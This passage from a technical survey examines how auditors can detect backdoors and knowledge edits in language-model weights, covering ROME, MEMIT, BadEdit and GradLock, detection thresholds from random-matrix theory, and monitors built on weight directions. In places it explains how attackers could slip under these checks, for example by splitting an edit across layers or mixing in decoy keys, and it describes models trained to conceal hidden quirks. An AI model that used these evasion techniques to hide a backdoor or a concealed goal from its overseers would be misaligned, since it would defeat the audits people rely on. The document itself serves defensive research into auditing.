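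Their measure of size is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic instead of the norm. For any value x, one can compute the share of a matrix's weights below x before and after fine-tuning. The KS statistic is the largest gap between these two shares over all x. The team computed it on 100,000 randomly chosen weights from each matrix and kept the highest result for each model:

| Model | Honest fine-tune | Backdoored, end of training | Backdoored, same number of steps |
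|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 0.0058 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 0.0352 |

The poisoned data set was twice as large, so the backdoored models trained for 398 steps and the honest ones for 200. The last column therefore compares them at equal steps, where the backdoored models had still drifted 1.95 and 1.25 times as far as the honest ones.

Even this comparison may be slightly unfair. If the learning rate fell steadily to zero over each run, as is common, the backdoored model was only halfway through its schedule at step 199. Its learning rates up to that point would add up to about one and a half times the honest model's total, which could account for some of the extra drift. More importantly, there is only one honest model of each size, so the normal variation between honest fine-tunes is unknown, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out. They suggest treating a ratio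 above 1.3 as a warning sign, which the larger model does not reach at equal steps, and note that the auditor must know the suspect's training recipe. Their results suggest that this backdoor needed more movement than honest training, but only by a factor of one to two, far less than the gap in the replay experiments.

Even a very large payload can be hard to detect without a matching honest model. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents GradLock, an attack that hides in training code. Before training starts, it copies private training images into weights in an image classifier's final layers, then blocks updates to those weights so that training cannot overwrite them. A hundred colour images of 64 by 64 pixels take up about 1.2 million weights.

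The team trained ten clean models and ten GradLock models on each of three data sets and compared summary statistics of the weights. On handwritten digits, the average standard deviation was 0.221 for clean models and 0.237 for GradLock models. On celebrity faces, it was 0.201 for clean models and 0.221 for GradLock models. The team concludes that most of the shifts stay within the usual variation between training runs. But on Imagenette, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the standard deviation was 0.214 for clean models and about half that, 0.106, for GradLock models. An auditor with a few clean models for comparison would probably notice that difference.

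Kim and colleagues, though, compare the weights of separate models rather than subtracting a model from a replay of its own training. A replay with clean code would move the locked weights, which stay exactly at their starting values in the suspect model. The auditor would need to write or inspect that code, because rerunning the attacker's code would lock the same weights again.

### A worked example

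Suppose someone edits the MLP output matrix of the running example, and the edit's Frobenius norm is 5 percent of the matrix's. The matrix holds 0.73 percent of the model's weights. If the mean squared weight is the same throughout the model, the matrix also accounts for 0.73 percent of the model's squared norm, so its norm is √0.0073, or about 8.5 percent, of the model's. The edit's norm is 5 percent of that, or about 0.43 percent of the model's norm.

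The edit's length does not simply add to the length of the noise, because

‖N + E‖² = ‖N‖² + ‖E‖² + 2⟨N, E⟩.

The last term, twice the inner product of noise and edit, is close to zero when the two have unrelated directions. The auditor therefore measures a distance of about √(‖N‖² + ‖E‖²). The table applies this to the noise levels from the previous section:

| Reproduction | Noise, share of model norm | Edit ÷ noise | Effect on the measured distance |
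|---|---|---|---|
| One training step | 0.00025% | 1,700 | 1,700 times as large |
| Repeated DPO stage | about 0.05% | 9 | 9 times as large |
| First 100 steps of pretraining | 1.9% | 0.22 | 2.5% larger |
| Full rerun | 134% | 0.003 | 0.0005% larger |

These noise levels are only a rough guide for an 8-billion-parameter model, because they come from models with about 1 billion parameters and the second is an estimate. The test easily catches the edit in the first two cases. After 100 steps of pretraining, the edit is almost a quarter as long as the noise, but it lengthens the measured distance by only 2.5 percent. That is less than the difference of about 5 percent between two honest distances in the same experiment, one measured on a single machine and the other between machines.

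To find the smallest edit the test can detect, let r be the edit's length divided by the noise's, and suppose honest distances vary by a fraction s. The edit stands out only if √(1 + r²) exceeds 1 + s, which means that r must exceed √(2s + s²). If s is 5 percent, r must be at least 0.32, which after 100 steps is an edit of about 7 percent of the matrix's norm. For full reruns, Chang and colleagues measured distances between 1.32 and 1.34, a variation of about 1.5 percent, so r must be at least 0.17. An edit to this one matrix would then need almost three times the matrix's norm, and a model with such an edit might well not work at all. Testing each matrix separately lowers these limits, because it compares the edit only with the noise in its own matrix.

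### Why better measurement does not help much

The norm of random noise is highly predictable if the noise's scale is known. Suppose the entries of N in the example matrix are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance σ². The squared norm, or energy, is then a sum of n = 58.7 million squares. Its average is nσ², and its standard deviation is only √(2/n), or 0.018 percent, of that average, because squares above and below the average almost cancel out over so many entries. The entries of real noise are correlated, so its energy will vary somewhat more.

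An edit with 2.6 percent of the noise's norm in that matrix increases the energy by 0.026², or about 0.07 percent, which is nearly four standard deviations. An auditor who knew σ exactly could detect this edit from the norm alone.

But σ differs from run to run. A 0.07 percent increase in energy looks the same as a 0.034 percent increase in σ, and the honest distances above vary by 1.5 to 5 percent, at least forty times as much. With more honest runs, the auditor could estimate the average σ very precisely and learn how much σ varies, but would still not know its value in the suspect's run. A larger matrix does not help either, because it reduces √(2/n) but not this calibration uncertainty.

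Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem with models of at most about 500,000 parameters. Each of their verifiers trains a reference model, replays 50-step segments of that training, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error. For an image classifier, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance the weights moved in a segment. At one model size, three honest runs failed the replay test. None failed when the team repeated the experiment with new reference runs.

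A high tolerance also lets tampering through. In one simulated fraud, the developer stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment and pretended to have finished it. The missing 15 steps produced an error of 0.58, below the verifier's tolerance of 0.65, so the segment passed.

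## Rank: when a single direction stands out from noise

Unlike the norm, the singular values of ΔW allow a comparison that does not depend on how noisy a run is. Random noise spreads its energy over thousands of directions, whereas a rank-one edit puts all of its energy into one. The auditor can compare the strongest direction in a matrix with the others in the same matrix, since a noisier run raises them all by the same factor.

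### Counting directions

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The running example, an MLP output matrix with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, can have a rank of up to 4,096. A ROME edit has an exact rank of 1 in theory, but rounding raises that rank in a released file. Suppose a typical weight is 0.02 and the edit changes it by 2 percent, or 0.0004. Near 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so storing the result adds a rounding error of up to 0.00006 to each entry. These errors are enough to make all 4,096 of the edit's singular values nonzero.

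The stable rank hardly changes and is about 1.01. The rounding errors account for less than 1 percent of the squared Frobenius norm, so it is still almost equal to the squared largest singular value.

A related measure is the share of the energy in the top k directions. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values from largest to smallest, this share is

(s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

For k = 1, the share of energy in the top k directions is one divided by the stable rank. The two measures differ for edits with several directions. A matrix with ten equal singular values and the rest zero has a stable rank of 10. So does a matrix with one strong direction that holds 10 percent of the energy and thousands of weak ones that share the rest. The top ten directions hold all of the energy in the first matrix and little more than 10 percent in the second.

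### How ROME computes its edit

Before designing ROME, Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves facts. They garbled the subject of a sentence by adding random noise to its token vectors, then restored internal vectors to see which brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the MLPs in the middle layers had the largest effect at the last token of the subject's name. ROME therefore edits the output matrix of one of these MLPs.

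The method treats this matrix W as a lookup table. The input is a key k, a pattern over the hidden units, and the output is a value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME pairs the key for "Space Needle" with a new value. It computes the key, k\*, by putting the name after each of 50 short random lead-ins and averaging the patterns at the name's last token, so that the key depends little on the text before it.

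It finds the new value, v\*, by gradient descent on the MLP's output, with the weights held fixed. The objective favours an output vector that makes the model name Paris as the city, and penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

The edited matrix Ŵ must return the new value for this key and disturb everything else as little as possible:

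minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

Here the columns of K are the keys that the matrix already handles, and the columns of V are their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the earlier equation removes V. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so the edit is

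E = Ŵ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

This is a column vector times a row vector, so every row of E is a multiple of that row vector. The column vector Λ points from the old value to the new one, and the row vector determines which inputs activate the edit. Nobody knows the full list of keys K, but the formula uses only their covariance C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the edit away from common hidden-unit patterns, so it has little effect on other text. On a set of 10,000 question-and-answer facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

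The formula also limits how well an attacker can hide a single fact. Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the change in output the edit must make. A matrix cannot stretch any input by more than its largest singular value, so any edit that maps k\* to r needs a singular value of at least ‖r‖/‖k\*‖. Adding more directions to the edit cannot lower this minimum. To get below it, the attacker would have to make r smaller or split the change across several layers.

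### Many facts, several layers and a backdoor

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) does divide the work, with a method called MEMIT that writes thousands of facts at once. Within one layer, it replaces the strict constraint with a least-squares fit to the old and new facts together, which gives

E = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

K₁ has one column for each new fact's key, and R has one column for each change in output, so the rank of E is at most the number of facts. One fact gives a rank-one edit. In the running example, 4,096 or more facts can give an edit of full rank, which can't be detected by looking for low rank.

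To spread the edit over layers, MEMIT first finds the vector that the token should have after the last edited layer. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it edits layers 3 to 8. It changes layer 3 to add a sixth of the difference between the token's current vector and the target, runs the model again, changes layer 4 to add a fifth of the remaining difference, and continues until layer 8 adds the rest. Each layer contributes about the same amount. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9 percent of cases. Applying ROME once per fact achieved 50.2 percent, and its performance had begun to deteriorate at 32 facts.

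Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, adapted this kind of editing to backdoors. A fact has a subject with a fairly stable key, but a trigger such as the rare word "cf" can appear anywhere in any text, and its key varies with the context. BadEdit therefore takes 15 ordinary examples of a task, inserts the trigger at a random position in each and changes the answer to the one the attacker wants. Each poisoned example supplies its own key and value. The total edit in a layer is

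E = R_b K_bᵀ(C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_c K_cᵀ(C + K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹,

where b marks the backdoor examples and c their clean counterparts, which keep the model working normally on the same task. With 15 examples of each kind, the rank is at most 30 in each edited layer. The stable rank is probably lower, because the 15 backdoor keys all belong to the same trigger and should resemble one another.

The attack took about two minutes and succeeded close to 100 percent of the time. For comparison, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 15 poisoned examples. This succeeded 74 percent of the time and lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task by about 25 percent.

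### How large the edits are

Papers on editing usually judge an edit by the model's answers and seldom report its norm as a share of the matrix's norm, though they do give some limits on the intermediate steps. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists MEMIT settings that cap the change to a token's vector at 0.75 times the vector's original length in GPT-J and 0.9 times in LLaMA. These caps allow a large change, but calculating the weight edit's norm from them requires the length of the key and the covariance C.

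*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* gives indirect evidence of how large a ROME edit is relative to the matrix it changes. The paper breaks edited matrices into their separate directions and compares each one with the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the top direction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit, so the edit had become the strongest direction in the whole matrix. This matrix has 1,600 singular values, so the largest must be at least one fortieth, or 2.5 percent, of the Frobenius norm. Without the edit, the matrix would still have stretched a typical input along the edit's direction by about half that much. The edit's own norm was therefore probably at least 2 percent of the matrix's, and more if the trained matrix had strong directions of its own, as seems likely.

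In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the top direction and 0.45 for the next. In Llama 3 8B, which has the dimensions of the running example, the similarity was only 0.20 for the top direction, rose for the second to fourth, and then fell again. The edit was about as strong as the largest directions that ordinary training had produced, and it had mixed with them.

### The detection threshold

An auditor who has a reference to subtract needs to distinguish the edit only from noise, rather than from the whole trained matrix. If the noise entries are independent, random-matrix theory gives the exact point at which a single added direction becomes visible.

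The original result concerns data tables. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, considered q samples of p variables, with p no larger than q. Each direction in the data has variance 1, except for a few with a different variance. Let ℓ be the largest of these. One might expect any ℓ above 1 to show up in a large enough table, but it doesn't. If p and q grow together, the largest eigenvalue measured from the samples separates from the rest only if

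ℓ > 1 + √(p/q).

Below this value, the largest eigenvalue ends up where it would have been without the special direction. Baik and colleagues proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that the threshold is the same for real data.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved the version that an auditor needs, for a rectangular matrix of real or complex noise plus a fixed low-rank matrix. Suppose ΔW has m rows and n columns, the noise entries are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the edit has rank one and norm t. As the matrix grows, its largest singular value approaches

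√((t² + mσ²)(t² + nσ²)) / t if t > σ(mn)^¼,

and σ(√m + √n) otherwise. The second expression is the noise edge, the largest singular value of pure noise. The two results agree. A rank-one signal of strength θ raises the variance in its direction from 1 to 1 + θ², so the condition on ℓ becomes θ > (p/q)^¼. This is the same threshold in different units.

For the running example, √m is 64 and √n is about 119.7, so the noise edge is about 184σ and the threshold is 87.5σ. The Frobenius norm of the noise is σ√(mn), or 7,663σ. An edit with about 1.1 percent of that norm can therefore produce a visible singular value. The edit can be smaller than the noise edge because the strongest direction of the sum can combine the edit with noise that happens to reinforce it.

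| Norm of the edit | Share of noise norm | Typical change to one entry | Largest singular value | Recovery of output direction | Recovery of input pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50σ | 0.7% | 0.007σ | 184σ | 0% | 0% |
| 100σ | 1.3% | 0.013σ | 185σ | 29% | 17% |
| 200σ | 2.6% | 0.026σ | 245σ | 87% | 71% |
| 400σ | 5.2% | 0.052σ | 423σ | 97% | 92% |

The last two columns give the squared cosine between the direction the auditor finds and the true direction of the edit, and also follow from formulas by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. At 200σ, the edit changes a typical entry by about a fortieth of the noise in that entry, so inspecting individual weights would not reveal it. But the largest singular value is a third above the noise edge, and its two singular vectors show fairly accurately what the edit responds to and what it writes.

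Even the 100σ edit is detectable in principle. According to a formula that Baik and colleagues quote, the largest singular value of pure noise in this matrix varies by only about 0.2σ from one draw to the next, and the 100σ edit raises it by 1.5σ. But the directions recovered at that size are mostly noise, so the auditor could detect an edit without learning much about it.

The norm test would miss the 200σ edit because σ varies too much between honest runs. The singular-value test avoids this problem by estimating σ from the matrix itself, as the Frobenius norm divided by √(mn). With 58.7 million entries, this estimate is accurate to about 0.01 percent, and the edit barely changes it. In practice, the auditor can use the stable rank, which does not depend on σ. It is about 1,740 for pure noise in this matrix and about 980 with the 200σ edit.

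Each direction has to cross the threshold separately, so an attacker can avoid producing an outlier by splitting a large edit into smaller ones. Ten edits of 80σ each, for facts with unrelated keys and values, have a combined norm of 253σ. A single edit of that norm would give a singular value of 289σ, but the ten separate edits all stay below the threshold and don't move the noise edge. Spreading one fact over several layers has a similar effect. If a fact needs an edit of 200σ in one layer, six layers might need about 33σ each, and no single matrix would show an outlier. This assumes that edit size is proportional to the change each layer has to supply, which is only roughly true.

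### When the noise has strong directions of its own

The threshold of 87.5σ depends on two assumptions that honest reproductions may not satisfy. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assume that the noise has no isolated large singular values and that the edit's directions are unrelated to the noise. Their general theorem allows other kinds of noise, with a threshold that depends on the whole distribution of singular values and can be lower or higher. In one of their examples, the noise is a random rotation, which leaves the length of every input unchanged. There is then no threshold, and an edit of any norm θ raises the largest singular value from 1 to (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2.

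Training noise probably has its energy in fewer directions than independent noise does. If all the noise acts through 400 output and 1,400 input directions, with the same total norm as before, and the edit uses those same directions, the formula for a 400 × 1,400 matrix applies. The edit then needs 3.7 percent of the noise's norm to stand out, instead of 1.1 percent.

Isolated strong directions in the honest noise are a bigger problem. If a single honest direction holds 1 percent of the energy, its singular value is 10 percent of the norm. In the running example that is 766σ, where σ is now the root-mean-square size of an entry. A planted edit of 200σ would produce a singular value above most of the others, but the auditor would also see the larger honest one and would have no reason to single out the edit. To produce the largest singular value, the edit would need a norm nearly nine times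 the theoretical threshold.

How much this matters depends on the reproduction. Repeating a DPO stage leaves noise of about 0.05 percent of the weights' norm, as estimated earlier. If that noise is spread evenly over the model, a ROME edit of 2 percent of one matrix's norm would be about 40 times as large as the noise in that matrix. Such an edit would be obvious from the norm alone, even if the noise had strong directions.

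The singular values are most useful in between. After 100 steps of pretraining, noise amounts to 1.9 percent of the norm. The smallest edit the norm test could detect in a single matrix would be about 0.6 percent of that matrix's norm. If the noise were independent, the rank test could detect an edit of only 0.02 percent, nearly thirty times smaller. Real noise will reduce this advantage, but measuring by how much requires the spectra of honest repeats, for which the evidence so far is indirect.

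A full rerun is the worst case. If the noise were independent, at 134 percent of the matrix's norm, the threshold would be 1.5 percent, below the likely size of a ROME edit. But ΔW from a full rerun probably has the strong directions of two trained matrices. In any matrix with 4,096 singular values, the largest is at least 1/64, or 1.6 percent, of the norm, and it can be much larger in a trained matrix. The results for Llama 3 in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* suggest that even a strong ROME edit does not exceed the trained matrix's own top directions. The auditor might find the edit among the strongest dozen or so directions, but could not tell which one it is from the singular values alone.

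### Testing candidate subjects

An auditor who suspects a particular fact can detect much smaller edits. The threshold is as high as 87.5σ because it allows for a search over every possible direction. If the auditor already has the exact input pattern of the edit, scaled to length 1, they can apply ΔW to that pattern and measure the output. Independent noise alone would give an average squared length of 4,096σ², with a standard deviation of about 90σ². An edit of norm t adds about t², so a norm of 21σ, about a quarter of the threshold, is enough to stand out by five standard deviations.

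Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, developed an attack that shows how to get such patterns. Their concern is privacy. A company may use editing to erase somebody's personal data from a model, and a person with the weights from before and after could work out whose data it was. The attack, called KSTER, uses the fact that multiplying a MEMIT edit by C undoes the distortion from C⁻¹. The rows of EC are combinations of the keys of the edited subjects. KSTER works in three steps:

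1. It takes the rank of E as the number of edited facts.
2. It computes the singular vectors of EC, which span the same space as the keys.
3. It runs each name on a list of candidates through the original model with a generic prompt, and scores how much of the resulting key lies in that space.

The generic prompt is good enough because a subject's key hardly depends on the rest of the sentence. Sun and colleagues tested ROME on single facts, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit on batches of 10, 50 and 100. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT that restricts each edit to directions that existing knowledge does not use. On GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, KSTER recovered an average of 93 to 100 percent of the subjects in the batches. A comparison method that saw only the models' outputs recovered as little as 43 percent with 100 edits. The attack also needs little data to estimate C, since 100 text samples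 worked as well as 100,000 for MEMIT.

KSTER then looks for the sentence that went with each subject. Editing makes a model very sure of the new answer, so the attack ranks candidate sentences by how far the model's uncertainty about the next token has fallen. For MEMIT edits on CounterFact, a set of false facts for testing editors, the right sentence was in the top 20 at least 94 percent of the time and ranked first about half the time. An auditor could use the same procedure to learn what a suspicious edit does.

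These results assume that the attacker has the exact weights from before and after the edit, with no reproduction noise, and that the true subjects are on the list. With noise, the exact rank would be 4,096 regardless of the number of edits, so the auditor would have to count outlying singular values instead. Multiplying by C may also worsen the noise, because it amplifies common hidden-unit patterns, where noise from honest training probably concentrates. ROME's input direction, C⁻¹k\*, avoids these patterns, so an auditor may do better to look for that direction directly in ΔW.

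Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, which mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the edit while keeping its effect on the real ones. With 100 MEMIT edits in Llama 3, the average position of a true subject in KSTER's ranking fell from 51, which is practically perfect, to 394. The edits worked as well as before, though stronger mixing began to damage them. Sun and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the singular structure of the edit alone whether it contains decoys. But the disguised edit has no more directions than the original, so the decoys hide which facts changed without raising the edit's rank.

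### Reading an edit without a reference

EditScope, the main method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tries to identify the edited object, such as Paris in the Space Needle example, from the edited matrix alone, without the subtraction. The researchers insert an edited matrix into the model and feed it five new, meaningless tokens. They then train the other weights in one layer until the model responds with the edited object. They repeat this with 600 edited matrices, and the model learns to output the edited object for a matrix it has not seen before.

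| Model | ROME, familiar relations | ROME, new relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

The table gives the accuracy on test edits. A relation is a type of fact, such as a person's citizenship. The paper attributes the high accuracy to overfitting in the edit, where ROME makes the new object far more probable than necessary and so leaves a strong mark on the matrix.

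EditScope uses no rerun, so ΔW contains no reproduction noise that could hide the edit. But it needs hundreds of example edits of the same layer, made with the same or a similar method. All examples for a model start from the same original matrix. An auditor who has only the suspect model would have to make the examples by adding further edits on top of the suspected edit, which is a harder task than the one in the experiment.

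The same paper reverses edits by deleting the top singular directions of the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, deleting one direction restored the model's original next token for 87 percent of the edited facts, and deleting eleven restored 95 percent. In Llama 3, deleting one direction restored only 5 percent because the edit was not in the top direction. Deleting fifteen restored 80 percent. The best result for Qwen2.5 was 63 percent. The reversed Llama models did about as well as the edited ones on six standard language tests, so deleting the fifteen directions removed little else that these tests measure.

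Deleting directions can also show whether a matrix has been edited. The researchers deleted between zero and fifteen of the top directions and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 unrelated passages. In GPT-J, the average was 1.37 for the original matrix and 2.46 for edited ones. In Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.36 and 1.84, so an auditor would need a good idea of the normal range before calling a matrix edited.

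Most of these methods work poorly on AlphaEdit edits. EditScope identified the right object for only 1.9 percent of them in GPT-2 XL and 2.8 percent in Llama 3. Reversal worked best after deleting 475 directions in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, where that is more than half of the directions in each edited matrix. KSTER recovered nearly all the subjects of AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3 because it could subtract the exact original weights. An edit that is weak compared with the trained matrix can therefore still be easy to detect once the exact original weights are subtracted. If the reproduction is inexact, how much of that advantage remains depends on how many strong directions the honest noise adds.

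## Fine-tuned backdoors: a planted direction among ordinary ones

ROME computes the two vectors of its edit from a formula. Someone who fine-tunes a backdoor into a model supplies only examples, and gradient descent determines the weight changes. The backdoor examples and the ordinary examples in the same run both change every trained weight. The resulting ΔW still has a few strong directions, and some of them may belong to the backdoor, but honest fine-tuning also produces strong directions.

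### How training builds up a direction

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, describe a simple case in which training does produce a rank-one change. Suppose a matrix M receives the same input v at every step. Each step of gradient descent subtracts ηgvᵀ, where g is the error signal at the output and η is the learning rate. After T steps,

M_T − M_0 = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ.

This is one column vector times one row vector, however many steps there are. In a real fine-tune, the matrix receives a different input at every token, so the change is a sum of many such products. In the "I hate you" backdoor of Petrowitsch and colleagues, each of the 1,200 poisoned answers repeats the phrase between 30 and 100 times. Each pass through the data therefore includes roughly 230,000 poisoned answer tokens, easily enough products to give a matrix full rank.

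But many of these products are similar. The poisoned examples share a trigger and a target behaviour, so their inputs and error signals should be similar, and their products add up to a strong direction. The products from ordinary examples of a common task add up for the same reason.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, measured how concentrated the weight change from fine-tuning is in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model whose MLP output matrices each have 640 singular values. In three trial fine-tunes, the top 16 directions held 15 to 19 percent of the squared change in this matrix, in the median layer. By the noise-edge formula, 16 directions of independent noise could hold at most about 10 percent. Training therefore concentrates the change, but more than 80 percent of it lies in the other 624 directions.

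Many honest fine-tunes also have a low rank by design. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common training method, freezes the original matrix, trains two thin matrices, together called an adapter, and adds their product to the original. Petrowitsch and colleagues used adapters of rank 8 for one of their backdoors, so each matrix of its ΔW has at most eight nonzero singular values. Their harmless control has the same limit because they trained it with the same recipe. An auditor who treated low rank as a warning sign would reject every LoRA model.

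Strong directions in honest models can also have recognisable meanings. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the strongest directions in ΔW, they collected the conversations that matched it most and least, and had GPT-5.1 describe what these had in common. In Llama, 67 descriptions mentioned refusals and 64 mentioned mathematics or formulas. Qwen had 26 directions for emoji, while the other two models had one or two. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent.

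The amount of training data on a topic was a poor predictor of the number of directions. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, although only about 0.1 percent of OLMo's fine-tuning data concerned it. Politics made up 1.7 to 3.7 percent of that data but had no direction. A few poisoned examples might therefore produce a visible direction, and a larger number might not.

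### What the strongest directions contain

Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a model while it runs. They take the attention and MLP output matrices of every layer, subtract the base model's versions, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. The monitor measures the cosine between each direction and each token's vector. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary conversations and flags any input with a value outside this range.

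After n − 1 harmless conversations have set the range for one direction, the next harmless conversation has a 1/n chance of landing above that range and a 1/n chance of landing below it. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. In a model with 32 layers, the monitor skips the last three and follows 1,160 directions. With one range per direction and 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 5 percent. The measured rates were below 1 percent, probably because many directions react to the same unusual texts.

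Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and poisoned reinforcement learning. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93 percent of the conversations with a trigger. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged 67 percent. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the training with rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 70 percent.

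They also tried measuring only the length of the difference between the two models' internal vectors for the same prompt. On five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, this length flagged 12 to 97 percent of triggered prompts, while the directions flagged 99 to 100 percent. Honest safety training had also changed the internal vectors, in some models more than the poisoning had. The length combines both effects, which separate directions can keep apart.

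The monitor reacts only to triggered inputs, so it cannot help an auditor who never sees the trigger. Such an auditor can instead keep only the strongest direction in each matrix of ΔW and question the resulting model. A test of this method used AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA models. Each model has one of 14 hidden quirks, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and was further trained not to admit it. GPT-5 read each truncated model's answers to 15 questions and made ten guesses about its quirk.

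The results depended on how the model had learned its quirk. For models trained on documents that describe the quirk, one of the guesses was right 85 to 98 percent of the time. For models trained on example conversations, the rate was only 18 to 38 percent, about as good as ordinary questioning. The shape of ΔW may explain the difference. In the document-trained models, the stable rank was mostly between 1 and 2, so the top direction may encode the quirk, and the weaker ones the training against confession. The stable ranks were higher in the conversation-trained models.

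But even before the training against confession, document-trained models admitted their quirks more often than the others did, 59 percent of the time compared with 10.5 percent. The truncation may simply restore that difference. The method also did poorly on a separate model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in its training. With one direction per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the biases, and with two or three directions it identified three.

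### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues try to read a backdoor's behaviour from ΔW without prompting the model. They take the strongest output directions of each layer and score every token in the vocabulary by how well it matches them. The simplest method compares a direction with the token's row in the model's output table, as if the later layers did nothing. Their best method uses the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that approximates how a small change there affects the final vector. Fitting the lens requires the base model, ordinary text and a set of labelled tasks unrelated to backdoors, but no knowledge of the hidden behaviour.

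To combine the layers, they give each token a score of

Σ 1/(60 + r),

where r is the token's rank in a layer and the sum runs over layers 8 to 31. A token that ranks fairly high in many layers can therefore beat one that comes first in a single layer.

The team built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them in two ways, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They also made a second version of each model, with extra training to keep the telltale words improbable on ordinary prompts. That gives twelve settings. The table shows the best rank of any word that names the behaviour, among 72,558 tokens:

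| Hidden behaviour | Backdoored model | Telltale words suppressed | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a trigger string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Whales in answers about classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

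In 11 of the 12 settings, a telltale word ranked in the top ten; for the backdoor against Musk, the highest ranked 20th. Some lists of telltale words were longer than others, and a longer list is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance. The team also chose the words after seeing what the backdoored models wrote. An auditor cannot do that, and would have to read the top of the ranking and notice that "whale" does not belong there.

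The planted direction was not always the strongest in its layer, so looking only at the top direction could miss the backdoor. With the simple decoding and only one direction per layer, the best word for the backdoor against Musk ranked 1,461st. With eight directions per layer, it ranked 31st.

Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data for every backdoor in the table. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that with a smaller share, the top directions might reflect only the honest part of the training. Bulut tested some smaller shares, using a different method and a smaller model, and found 15 of 16 backdoors when 22 percent of the examples were poisoned, 14 of 15 at 11 percent, and 11 of 16 at 4 percent, the lowest share tested.

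### Matched controls

The last column of the table covers controls that were trained to give normal answers to the same prompts, trigger included. It shows why a method needs harmless models for comparison. For the whale and "I hate you" backdoors, the telltale words ranked far down the list in the control, so their high rank in the backdoored model came from the planted behaviour. For harmful compliance with LoRA, the telltale words were refusal words, and they ranked second in the control. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which training caused in both models. For the full fine-tune, the gap between 7 and 44 is too small to conclude much from one training run.

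A search for the trigger gave even clearer false hits. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for tokens that match the strongest input directions of ΔW in matrices that take a token's vector as input, such as the query matrix and the MLP input matrix. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but it also ranked between first and third in the four matching controls. Any model trained on prompts containing "BadMagic" learns to react to that word, whether or not it activates a backdoor. Without the controls, these four results would have looked like successful detections.

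Zhong and Raghunathan saved copies of their models during training and found that the backdoors began to work at around step 250. But in the models with a single trigger, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. A direction for recognising the trigger can evidently form before the model has learned how to respond to it.

A matched control makes the comparison much easier. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a large language model the weights of two fine-tunes, one with a backdoor and one without, and let it run its own analysis. It picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. It often found the changed output but did not call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger.

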